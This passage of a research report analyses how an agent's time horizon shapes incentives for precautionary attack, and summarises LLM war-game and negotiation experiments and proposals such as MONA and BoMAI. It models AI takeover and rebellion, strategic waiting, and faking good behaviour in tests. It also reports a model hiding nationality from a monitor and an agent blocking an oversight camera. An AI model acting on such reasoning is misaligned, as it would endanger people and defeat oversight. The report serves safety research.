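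The machine in the model wants zinc, perhaps to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. In the version closest to Olson's, people can neither punish the machine nor escape from it. It can seize everything, which brings S in the first period but only s in each later one, because people have less means or reason to produce. Or it can take a smaller share, T, in every period. (Buying the zinc is also possible but always worse for the machine.) Taking the smaller share is at least as good if

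T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose seizing everything yields S = 10 now and s = 1 in each later period, while taxing yields T = 4 every period. Taxing is worth more when the discount factor δ is above 0.67, which corresponds to an effective horizon of three periods. At δ = 0.5, seizing is worth 11 and taxing 8, but at δ = 0.9, seizing is worth 19 and taxing 40. This condition has the same form as the one for cooperation under grim trigger, except that the future loss comes from lost production instead of retaliation.

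When a longer future restrains attack, the danger comes from impatient agents. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. Those features could let it last for centuries, but it could still value only the near future. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon may also have a short horizon, however little it discounts the future.

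Two other versions of the model give people some bargaining power. In the first, they can flee to a rival machine that takes less. The same inequality applies, but s is now what the first machine can take after they leave. In the second, the machine has only one chance to take anything, and people can produce just enough to live on and ask it to pay in advance for more. The machine should pay if β ≥ I/E, where β is the weight it gives to the delivery period, E is the value of the goods to it, and I is what it could gain by ignoring people. With E = 5 and I = 3, it should pay if β is at least 0.6. In each version, people do better when the machine is more patient.

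All of this assumes that human work remains worth having. Thompson argues from comparative advantage: a machine that can do everything better than people may still prefer to leave zinc to them and use its computing power for harder problems. But people also occupy land and use energy. Suppose the machine could seize everything, spend 50 on building mines of its own, and then earn 5 per period instead of the 4 it gets by taxing. Its best choice would depend on its horizon as follows:

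- below 3 periods, it seizes everything and accepts the fall in production;
- between 3 and 45 periods, it taxes;
- above 45 periods, it replaces people.

A very patient machine would therefore replace people to gain a small permanent improvement. Thompson grants that a self-sufficient machine might harm people as a side effect of its other activities, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. But a machine that does not need human goods may not want human payments either.

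The model also assumes that people are harmless. In the version without an escape, they have no choices, so sparing them never puts the machine at risk. In Saklakov's model of a machine facing shutdown, by contrast, the overseers endanger the machine and supply nothing that it would lose by overpowering them.

### Weighing income against danger

A single model can include both. The rule below is this report's own. Suppose an agent earns r per period from its own resources and a further T from a target that it leaves in place. In each period the target may ruin the agent with probability p, and everything else may do so with background hazard ε. The agent is very patient, and a strike would certainly succeed at negligible cost. The derivation has three steps:

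1. If the agent leaves the target alone, it can expect to last about 1/(p + ε) periods, so its future is worth (r + T)/(p + ε).
2. If it eliminates the target, it can expect to last about 1/ε periods on its own income, so its future is worth r/ε.
3. The second value is larger only if r(p + ε) > ε(r + T), which simplifies to

p/ε > T/r.

Eliminating a target benefits the agent only if the target adds proportionally more to the agent's danger than to its income. Suppose the agent earns 10 per period alone and 11 with the target, which adds a hazard of 0.1 per cent per period. If the background hazard is also 0.1 per cent, leaving the target alone is worth 5,500 and eliminating it is worth 10,000. If the background hazard is 2 per cent, leaving it alone is worth about 524 and eliminating it 500, so the agent should spare the target.

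Thompson's machine corresponds to p = 0, and Saklakov's to T = 0 and ε = 0. Under the rule, a little trade is enough to protect an almost harmless target. With a background hazard of 0.18 per cent per year, the agent should spare the one-in-a-million neighbour if trade with it adds more than about 0.06 per cent to the agent's income.

For less patient agents, the exact condition is p(H − 1) > T/r, where H is now the effective horizon adjusted for the background hazard, 1/(1 − δ(1 − ε)). Patience can only strengthen the case for a free strike on a dangerous target, but it can restrain attack when the strike also brings an immediate gain. Suppose the target adds 1 per period and has a hazard of 0.1 per cent, as before, and that eliminating it brings the agent a one-time gain of 10 on top of its own income.

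| Effective horizon H | Value of leaving the target alone | Value of eliminating it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 60 | Eliminate, for the spoils |
| 50 | 524 | 510 | Leave alone |
| 500 | 3,669 | 5,010 | Eliminate, for safety |

The agent should attack if its horizon is below about 11 periods or above about 89. Between those limits, it cares enough about the future to want the target's income, but not enough to attack just to remove such a small risk. A background hazard above about 1.1 per cent would keep the horizon below 89 periods at any discount factor, so more patience could then stop the agent from attacking but could not lead it to attack.

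A strike that might fail is less attractive. If failure means ruin, a very patient agent needs a chance of success above

(1 + T/r) · ε/(p + ε).

This is the earlier threshold for attacks that may fail, multiplied by 1 + T/r. When the target and the background are equally dangerous, the required chance of success rises from 50 to 55 per cent if the target adds a tenth to the agent's income, and an attack is not worthwhile even with certain success if the target doubles that income.

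The usual argument that both sides would prefer a bargain to war depends on both losing something by fighting, but a sufficiently powerful agent might lose almost nothing by striking. For this reason, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* limits its analysis to machines of roughly human-level power, and compares much stronger ones to people stepping on anthills.

The rule compares destroying a target with leaving it free, but an agent may be able to disarm the target and keep collecting T. If the target could produce as much under guard, a very patient agent would value this option at (r + T)/ε, more than either alternative. A useful target may therefore be spared but not left free. Heavy taxation could also raise p by giving the target more reason to resist, so even a selfish agent might do better by taking a smaller share and provoking less hostility.

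### Striking now or waiting

An agent with good reasons to attack eventually may still have reasons to keep the peace today. If it is growing stronger, an attack next year will be more likely to succeed, but the target may ruin it in the meantime. A very patient agent should wait another period if its chance of success, s, is growing proportionally faster than the hazard it faces by waiting:

Δs/s > p,

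where Δs is the increase in s over that period.

Suppose the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success now, and each period of preparation cuts its chance of failure by 2 per cent of the current level. The table shows when the agent should stop waiting.

| Hazard from the target per period | Chance of success at which to strike | Periods of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 66% | about 20 |
| 0.1% | about 95% | about 116 |
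| 0.01% | about 99.5% | about 228 |

The agent therefore leaves a less dangerous target in peace for longer, but if it does attack, it is more likely to succeed. If the hazard is low enough, the agent should never attack, because the target's contribution to the agent's income outweighs the danger.

Patience also lengthens the wait when victory would bring far more than the agent already has. Each period of delay reduces the value of the prize to an impatient agent, so impatience acts like an extra hazard. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent from the target, an agent with δ = 0.99 should strike when its chance of success reaches about 64 per cent, while one with δ = 0.999 should wait until it reaches about 91 per cent. An observer who saw only the first few dozen periods might mistake the second agent's patience for peacefulness.

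Trade can help the agent prepare. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* raises the possibility that a machine with a high chance of takeover might use trade to raise that chance further, for instance by claiming to have only short-term preferences and asking people to run scientific simulations. Paying a machine to cooperate now could make it harder for people to resist it later, so they have to consider what it can do with the money.

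The incentive to wait reverses if s is falling. Delay then brings both greater danger and a worse chance of success, so an agent that will ever attack should attack now. The declining state in Fearon's model is in a similar position, except that it fears worse peace terms. In a conflict between people and machines, either side could face a falling chance of success or worsening terms. Goldstein expects continual growth in AI capabilities to undermine peace agreements, because each side can foresee that the terms will change, and proposes capping that growth. A machine might see its chances falling if its developers were improving their monitoring or about to replace it with a newer system.

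As in Fearon's model, a credible promise to limit growth could prevent an early strike. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that advanced machines may be better than people at making such promises credible, for example by letting the other side inspect copies of themselves. Clifton cautions that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they acquire this ability.

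### Comparing cooperation with a risky fight

The chance that an attack will fail also matters because cooperation may already give the agent most of what it wants. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies this point to Steve Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals will all want resources and survival. Wanting resources is a reason to fight only if fighting is a better way to get them than cooperating. If P is the chance of winning, the machine should fight only if

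P · U(victory) + (1 − P) · U(defeat) > U(cooperation).

A machine that could plausibly defeat humanity, but can't be confident of doing so, is less threatening because it is less likely to win a fight and the risk of losing makes it less likely to start one. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the systems would get from cooperation and from victory.

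The reward needed to secure cooperation depends on how quickly the machine's desire for resources levels off. *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon on joint work that was mostly Shulman's, describes a machine with an 80 per cent chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20 per cent chance of being caught and shut down by its makers. If it places no value on shutdown, it should cooperate for any guaranteed reward that it values more than 80 per cent as much as the universe. A machine that wanted a modest number of copies of some genome might get them all from a trillionth of the universe, so it would prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10 per cent chance of the whole. If it wanted as many copies as the universe could hold, it would take the 10 per cent chance.

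In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argues that all but a narrow class of utility functions lead to risk aversion about resources. Risk-averse machines would accept credible offers of cooperation unless they were very likely to win a conflict. This conclusion is less secure because developers cannot yet choose a system's utility function with any precision. Clifton adds that a system with risk-seeking preferences would be more willing to fight.

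Patience affects this bargain differently depending on what would satisfy the machine. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives an example of a machine that would be content with a modest amount of money in total. The machine has a 50 per cent chance of rebelling successfully, and there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay it. People would have to offer a risk-neutral machine about 98 per cent of the universe at those odds, but an offer of about 394 dollars is enough with the example's risk-averse utility function. If the machine discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much to it. At 1 per cent a year, the wage would be about 1 cent a day, so a more patient machine would be cheaper to satisfy.

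A longer future encourages attack if the machine needs a steady supply of something, even a small one. Suppose people give it everything it can use in each period, but each period carries a 0.1 per cent chance that they will stop for good. A successful rebellion would secure the supply forever, and a failed one would end it. The machine should rebel if its chance of success is above 91 per cent at a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, 50 per cent at 0.999 and 9 per cent at 0.9999. Even if a patient machine's demands are small, people are not safe from it if it doubts they will keep meeting those demands. This applies to the machine that wants to make and guard exactly a million paperclips.

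Salamon regards small promises that people can keep quickly as more trustworthy than large ones, and expects the bargain to fail once a machine is more confident that it would win than that people would keep their promises. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* also warns that satisfying an AI system's preferences will not be enough once such systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.

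Salamon also mentions a very different restraint, extreme impatience, in which a machine cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape. This restraint works only if escaping takes longer than a second. In Thompson's model, seizing everything brings an immediate reward, so the same impatience would make the machine attack.

### What decides the direction

| Question | A longer horizon discourages attack if | A longer horizon encourages attack if |
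|---|---|---|
| When does the attacker benefit? | It gains at once and loses income later | It pays at once and gains safety or income later |
| Who can respond? | The victim or its allies survive to retaliate | Nobody able to retaliate survives |
| How long does victory last? | The loser recovers well within the attacker's horizon | The loser never recovers |
| What does the target supply? | More income than its danger justifies giving up (T/r > p/ε) | Too little income to make up for its danger (T/r < p/ε) |
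| Can the attacker replace the target's work? | No, or only with something less productive | Yes, with something more productive, at a one-time cost |
| How are the odds changing? | The attacker's chances are improving, so it can afford to wait | The attacker's chances are getting worse, so a patient attacker strikes early |
| What would satisfy the attacker? | A limited sum that others can pay soon | A supply that has to stay secure indefinitely |

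## What language models do when the horizon changes

Researchers can put a language model in charge of a simulated state, tell it how much time is left, and see whether it becomes more aggressive. This changes the length of the game but not the model's patience, so it is more like setting a fixed end date than lowering the discount factor. In the clearest results so far, a shorter horizon produces more attacks. These results are evidence about whether a long future restrains aggression, but they are much weaker evidence about the precautionary motive, which should grow as the horizon lengthens.

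### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, and each model played against itself once. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the one they announced. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

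The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, seeing only a verbal description of each and not its score. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850 and full strategic nuclear war 1,000. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that chose the higher rung, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two actions. A side won outright if its lead reached 5 points. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a winner lost no points for the destruction it caused.

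Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve ended at a stated deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The win–loss records below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Record, open-ended | Record, deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
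| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. Two of its games reached full nuclear war, but both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower rung and a random accident built into the simulation pushed its action to the top. Claude's record fell largely because GPT-5.2 had changed. Claude won all three of their open-ended games and lost all three of their deadline games.

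If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3 per cent of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the deadline is not the only other one, because the open-ended and deadline games used different stories. Most of the open-ended games concerned the loyalty of allies or a shift in power between a rising and a declining state. The deadline games concerned a race for minerals, an expected nuclear attack, a plot to overthrow the government and a military standoff. Some of the deadline prompts directly encouraged force, and the one about an expected attack included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. He also reports that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds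 of the expected-attack scenario, when the simulation did not enforce the deadline, so the alarming text alone was apparently not enough to make it escalate.

A deadline could encourage attack in two ways. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn, which should tempt a player whether it is winning or losing. A deadline also removes the chance to recover later, which matters only to the side that is behind. GPT-5.2's written reasoning points to the second. On the final turn of a mineral race, it wrote that it was losing, that "there is no future turn to recover", and that it faced certain defeat without nuclear use. It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Under a winner-takes-all rule, losing narrowly is as bad as losing everything, so the side that is behind risks little by gambling. If the rules had also counted surviving cities, the same deadline would have given the losing side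 much less reason to escalate.

Last-minute gambling cannot explain every deadline game, since half of them ended more than two turns before the deadline. In some of those games, a side may have attacked while its chances were still good because it expected them to get worse. In the mineral race, though, GPT-5.2 was trying to win territory before the final count and had no later danger to remove.

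### A game that ends with the first attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a known end by changing only what the players knew. Two agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The instructions rank the outcomes without giving them numbers. Attacking a peaceful opponent is best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst.

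Every game lasted at most ten periods, but in the baseline Chupilkin told the agents only that the number of periods was unknown. In a second version, Chupilkin told them there would be exactly ten. The other two versions kept the number unknown, but one added a third agent and the other let the agents exchange public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times. The table gives the share of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the differences Chupilkin reports.

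| Model | Unknown end | Exactly ten periods | Three agents | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 100% | 95% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| All | 65% | 100% | 81.3% | 42.5% |

When the models knew when the game would end, war broke out in every game. Claude Sonnet accounts for 20 of the 28 additional wars, because the other models already attacked in most baseline games.

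Few agents kept the peace until the last period and then attacked. With a known end, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period and only one in the tenth. The 20 that began after the first period followed almost seven periods of peace on average, so they tended to come shortly before the end. Early attacks were nearly as common without a known end, when 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. The known end therefore added nine immediate wars and 19 later ones.

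Many agents justified attacking by backward induction, the same reasoning that stops two neighbours from trading when they know which round is the last. Gemini reasoned back from period 10 to period 1 and concluded that immediate attack was the only rational plan. The ranking of the four outcomes is not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and payoffs add up over time. Two agents who hold back in period 9 and both attack in period 10 get 3 + 2 = 5 each, while an agent that attacks first in period 9 gets 4 and ends the game. Peace until the last period is then stable, as long as each side expects the other to keep it. The argument for immediate attack works if only the final outcome counts, but the instructions don't specify whether it does. The models may have been repeating a textbook argument about a different game, in which play continues after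 a betrayal.

Some agents gave a precautionary reason in the baseline. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This is a maximin rule, which picks the action with the least bad worst result, regardless of how likely that result is. An agent that followed it would attack no matter how unlikely the danger or how short the future, which may be why GPT-5's rate of war barely changed between versions of the game. Chupilkin classes 28 per cent of the baseline reasoning entries as precautionary or preemptive. That probably understates how often such reasoning led to war, because a peaceful game produced 20 entries, while a game with an immediate attack produced only two. Chupilkin also warns against treating the entries as direct evidence of what caused a choice.

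Models do not always attack early when the end of a game is hidden. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma described in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know the game would last 15 rounds cooperated about 89 to 95 per cent of the time throughout. A player betrayed in that game can retaliate in the next round, whereas a victim in Chupilkin's game never gets another move. The theory of retaliation would predict this difference in results, although the two experiments also used different instructions.

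Models respond less consistently when researchers vary the chance of another round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each round had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of being the last. At 75 per cent, Gemini always defected, which is the best choice in theory, but OpenAI's model always cooperated. The shorter future thus made that model gentler, although a deadline later made the newer GPT-5.2 more violent. *CoopEval* (2026) found that the chance of another round made no clear difference to cooperation in repeated games. In the experiments with students, by contrast, a longer future led to more fighting.

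*Coopshift* (2026) compared a message announcing the final round with one giving a 99 per cent chance of another round. The second message increased cooperation over a shared resource but hardly changed average contributions to a public good. It lowered claims in the traveller's dilemma, where two players do best together if both make high claims. The second message also told the models that their actions would be visible later and that they should maximise long-run points, so the two messages differed in more than the length of the future.

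### Whether models keep track of time

A deadline can change a model's behaviour only if the model takes account of it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job contract. Each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations when they were told the limit only at the start, and in 32 per cent when they were also told the remaining time at every turn. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of minutes, they reached a deal in at least 98 per cent.

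The agents could evidently bargain, but they did not adjust to the time left when they had to track it themselves. Asking them to estimate the elapsed time before each move raised the rate of deals from 2 to 36 per cent for GPT-5.1-chat-latest but slightly lowered it for GPT-5-mini. Repeatedly reminding them to act with urgency, without saying how much time was left, worked better than the countdown.

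Payne set his deadlines in turns, so GPT-5.2 probably registered them. A deadline several hours away might have had far less effect if nobody told the model how much time had passed. Payne's result is also harder to interpret because the urgency reminder worked and his deadline scenarios contained a lot of urgent language.

### How far wording shifts the results

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran an earlier war game in which one model plays eight nations for 14 simulated days. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each action by how far it escalated the conflict. Asking the model for private thoughts on how to balance objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the average score by 28 per cent, and asking for thoughts on de-escalation cut it by 57 per cent. Each request took fewer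 than 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800. Making the model's word choices less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. A short summary of research on escalation had little effect, so the instruction to think about de-escalation seems to have mattered more than knowledge of the subject. Each result comes from ten runs of a single model.

Larger models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among five responses to a crisis. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike made GPT-5.2 choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 4.2 percentage points more often. The largest increase for any model was 8.3 points. This suggests that threatening language explains only part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games, though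 a single multiple-choice question puts much less pressure on a model than a long crisis it is losing. The answers were also inconsistent: when each escalation question was asked five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of them.

Touchent's (2026) experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* comes closer to precautionary aggression. A model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. In one version, the model's side controls 55 per cent of a resource, its rival controls 10 per cent, and the model's side will win without launching. A strike can only remove any remaining doubt, and the rules attach no penalty to it.

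With an English prompt, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. One of Sonnet's explanations was that launching "eliminates all uncertainty". With a Japanese prompt, Sonnet never launched and often mentioned the harm to people, while GPT-5.2 still launched in 97 per cent of runs. Telling Sonnet to do all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full nuclear war in Payne's games, where the description of that option mentioned population centres. Touchent's prompt presented the decision as a move in a game and did not mention civilians, which may have made the models more likely to recommend a strike.

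Since an agent would lose nothing by striking, even a tiny doubt about victory would justify a strike if the agent cared only about winning. Touchent did not vary the size of that doubt or the number of rounds left, so the results show which models hold back when they have nothing to lose by attacking, but not how much they would give up for safety.

### Measured time preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested how models value the future by offering them a choice between 1,000 dollars now and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's answers, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Because hyperbolic weights fall slowly at long delays, they infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future. However, they left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, and the longest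 delay was five years.

In later tests, reported in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not show the regular responses to delay and reward that discounting requires, such as becoming more willing to wait as the later reward grows. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire on delayed rewards and found discount rates one-eighth to one-third of the human rate of about 0.013 per day. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses half its value after a delay of about 77 days at the human rate, and about 230 to 615 days at the models' rates. Reasoning step by step before answering made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient, so these rates are not fixed.

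Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account when choosing an investment. One option paid 20,000 dollars in six months and the other paid at least 100,000 dollars in ten years. The investor needed the money within one to five years, so only the first option would pay in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the second about half the time. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases.

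None of the studies covered here tests whether a model's answers about money predict what it does in a conflict. They may not, because a model has no use for 1,000 dollars and may just reproduce what people usually say. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an exchange in which a model wrote that it had based its answer on typical human impatience and had no preference of its own. That explanation is plausible, but it is also generated text, and so weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. In a war game, the model also speaks for a fictional leader, who may care more or less about the future than the model's answers about money suggest. And a stable discount rate could not by itself explain why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in one set of Payne's games and so violent in the other.

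### What a direct test would vary

No study covered here jointly varied the discount rate, the probability of a threat and the agent's losses from attacking. Payne changed whole scenarios, Chupilkin gave no sizes for the payoffs, and in Touchent's test the agent lost nothing by attacking. The newest models in these conflict experiments are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than GPT-6 Astra. Sonnet and Opus behaved very differently in Touchent's test, so later models may not resemble any of the models tested.

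A direct test could give a model a steady income and a neighbour that might end that income, then offer to remove the neighbour for a price. An agent that maximises expected income should pay up to the following amounts, measured in periods of income.

| Discount factor γ | Threat of 0.1% per period | Threat of 1% per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 49.7 |

If attacking costs 5 periods' income, the agent should attack when γ is 0.99 but not when it is 0.9, whichever threat it faces. If attacking costs 20 periods' income, the agent should attack only when γ is 0.99 and the threat is 1 per cent. A model that followed a maximin rule might attack in all four cases, and a model with a strong aversion to violence might not attack in any of them.

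Chupilkin left out numbers partly because they can prompt models to do arithmetic. A capable model might calculate the right answer from a table of payoffs but act differently in a crisis described in words, so researchers would need to run the test both ways. They could also try to change the model's patience instead of the rules. Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity and roughly tripled the odds that it would favour a long-term option over a short-term one. Nobody has yet reported whether a model altered this way would be quicker to attack.

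## Limiting the horizon of artificial agents

If looking far ahead gives an agent reason to eliminate remote threats, designers could try to shorten its time horizon. By the square law, an agent with a hundredth of the horizon should give up only about a ten-thousandth as much to eliminate a small recurring threat. A shorter horizon would help even if nobody knew the agent's ultimate goals. It would not help prevent attacks that benefit the agent immediately, and impatience makes some of those attacks more likely.

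### Bans and limits on autonomous operation

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell propose the simplest limit in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024). They argue that governments should not let anyone build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning systems that choose plans by how well those plans will serve a goal over a long period. For such an agent, deceiving people and escaping their control might be the best way to secure its goal or its reward. They also argue that tests could not reliably show that such an agent is safe. Testing a dangerous agent in the real world could cause irreversible harm, and in an artificial setting a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until its release.

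This argument is about what tests can rule out, so it does not show that any particular agent would attack. It applies best to patient agents, because only an agent that cares about the future has a reason to behave well in a test for the sake of a later opportunity.

Regulators would have to identify these agents before anyone built them. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that the only specific measure the five authors suggest is the computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses the same measure for a milder purpose. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and requires its provider to supply technical documentation, among other things.

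Osogami objects that recent agents owe much of their reasoning ability to computation they do while running, which a limit on training does not restrict. Counting that computation would be difficult, because many people can run the same agent at once and one agent can reuse results that another has stored. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, then sequences of T actions should carry low risk, and regulators can allow them. Osogami would prohibit sequences of thousands or millions of optimised actions, since nobody can be sure they are safe enough. To apply the rule, regulators would only have to count an agent's actions, not measure its effects on the world.

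The rule restricts an agent's opportunities but does not change its preferences. A patient agent that wanted to disable a rival could behave well in every short run until regulators allowed one long enough for the attack. It might also start a program that kept working after its own run had ended. Osogami assumes that people can recognise and exclude harmful single actions, which would be hard in that case. Gathering evidence of safety would also be slow, because a regulator would need about three million runs without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an incident was below one in a million per run, and would then have to repeat the test with slightly longer runs.

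### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, designed an agent that wants reward but has no use for power outside one room. They call it BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. The design works as follows:

1. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1.
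2. It chooses its actions only to maximise the total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed maximum length.
3. No information can leave the room until the operator opens the door. Pressing the button to open it ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for any steps that remain.
4. Anything the agent causes outside therefore happens too late to affect the rewards it is trying to maximise.

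Suppose a company across the city plans to switch the agent off next month. An agent with a longer horizon might try to talk the operator into sabotaging the company. The boxed agent would gain nothing from this, because its rewards for the episode would be final before the operator reached the street.

The operator can still threaten the agent's reward by leaving early. If an episode has 100 steps and there is a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that the operator will press the button to leave, the agent should give up as much as 5 steps' reward to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may seek power within the room. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. They reply that the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

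A subtler problem is that the rewards are stored in computer memory. As in the case of the camera and the magic box, the agent might take its true reward to be whatever number the memory ends up holding. It might then trick the operator into setting off outside events that change the number.

Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour world models that use little memory to simulate an episode. A model that tracks outside events while the door is shut should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen. They prove that, if this assumption holds, the probability that the agent eventually plans with a harmless model approaches 1 as the penalty on memory grows. Their evidence for the assumption is preliminary. Among programs that solved a set of standard control problems, those for larger problems generally used wider neural networks.

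Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. However, no computer could run the agent as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. The safety proof applies to the long run, and they offer only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. The agent would also learn to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

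### Approval in place of foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to systems that developers can train now. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. MONA teaches it to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

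where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval. The overseer approves of actions that look useful for the rest of the task, but must judge them without seeing how they turn out. The agent can still learn to lay foundations before building walls, because the overseer understands why foundations matter. It has no incentive to learn a long scheme whose early steps look pointless or harmful to the overseer.

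This training amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its present state and rewards but not any later ones. Disabling a rival that might interfere next year could benefit the agent only if the overseer approved of doing so today. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how far ahead the overseer looks. A general who believed in attacking rising powers early could train an agent that recommended preventive war, even though the agent was optimising a single step.

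In two of the experiments, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on tasks with two steps. In the first task, the model had to write ten tests for a computer program and then a program that passed them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor programs that passed them. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it had never seen. The researchers did ten training runs with each method.

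The second task was to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as was possible without nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

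The third experiment is the closest to precautionary aggression. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can use one box to block the camera's view, then push both boxes into the hole and earn 2 points. Blocking the camera is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to do it, but the fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to optimise over more steps to perform well, but they could still find a horizon at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

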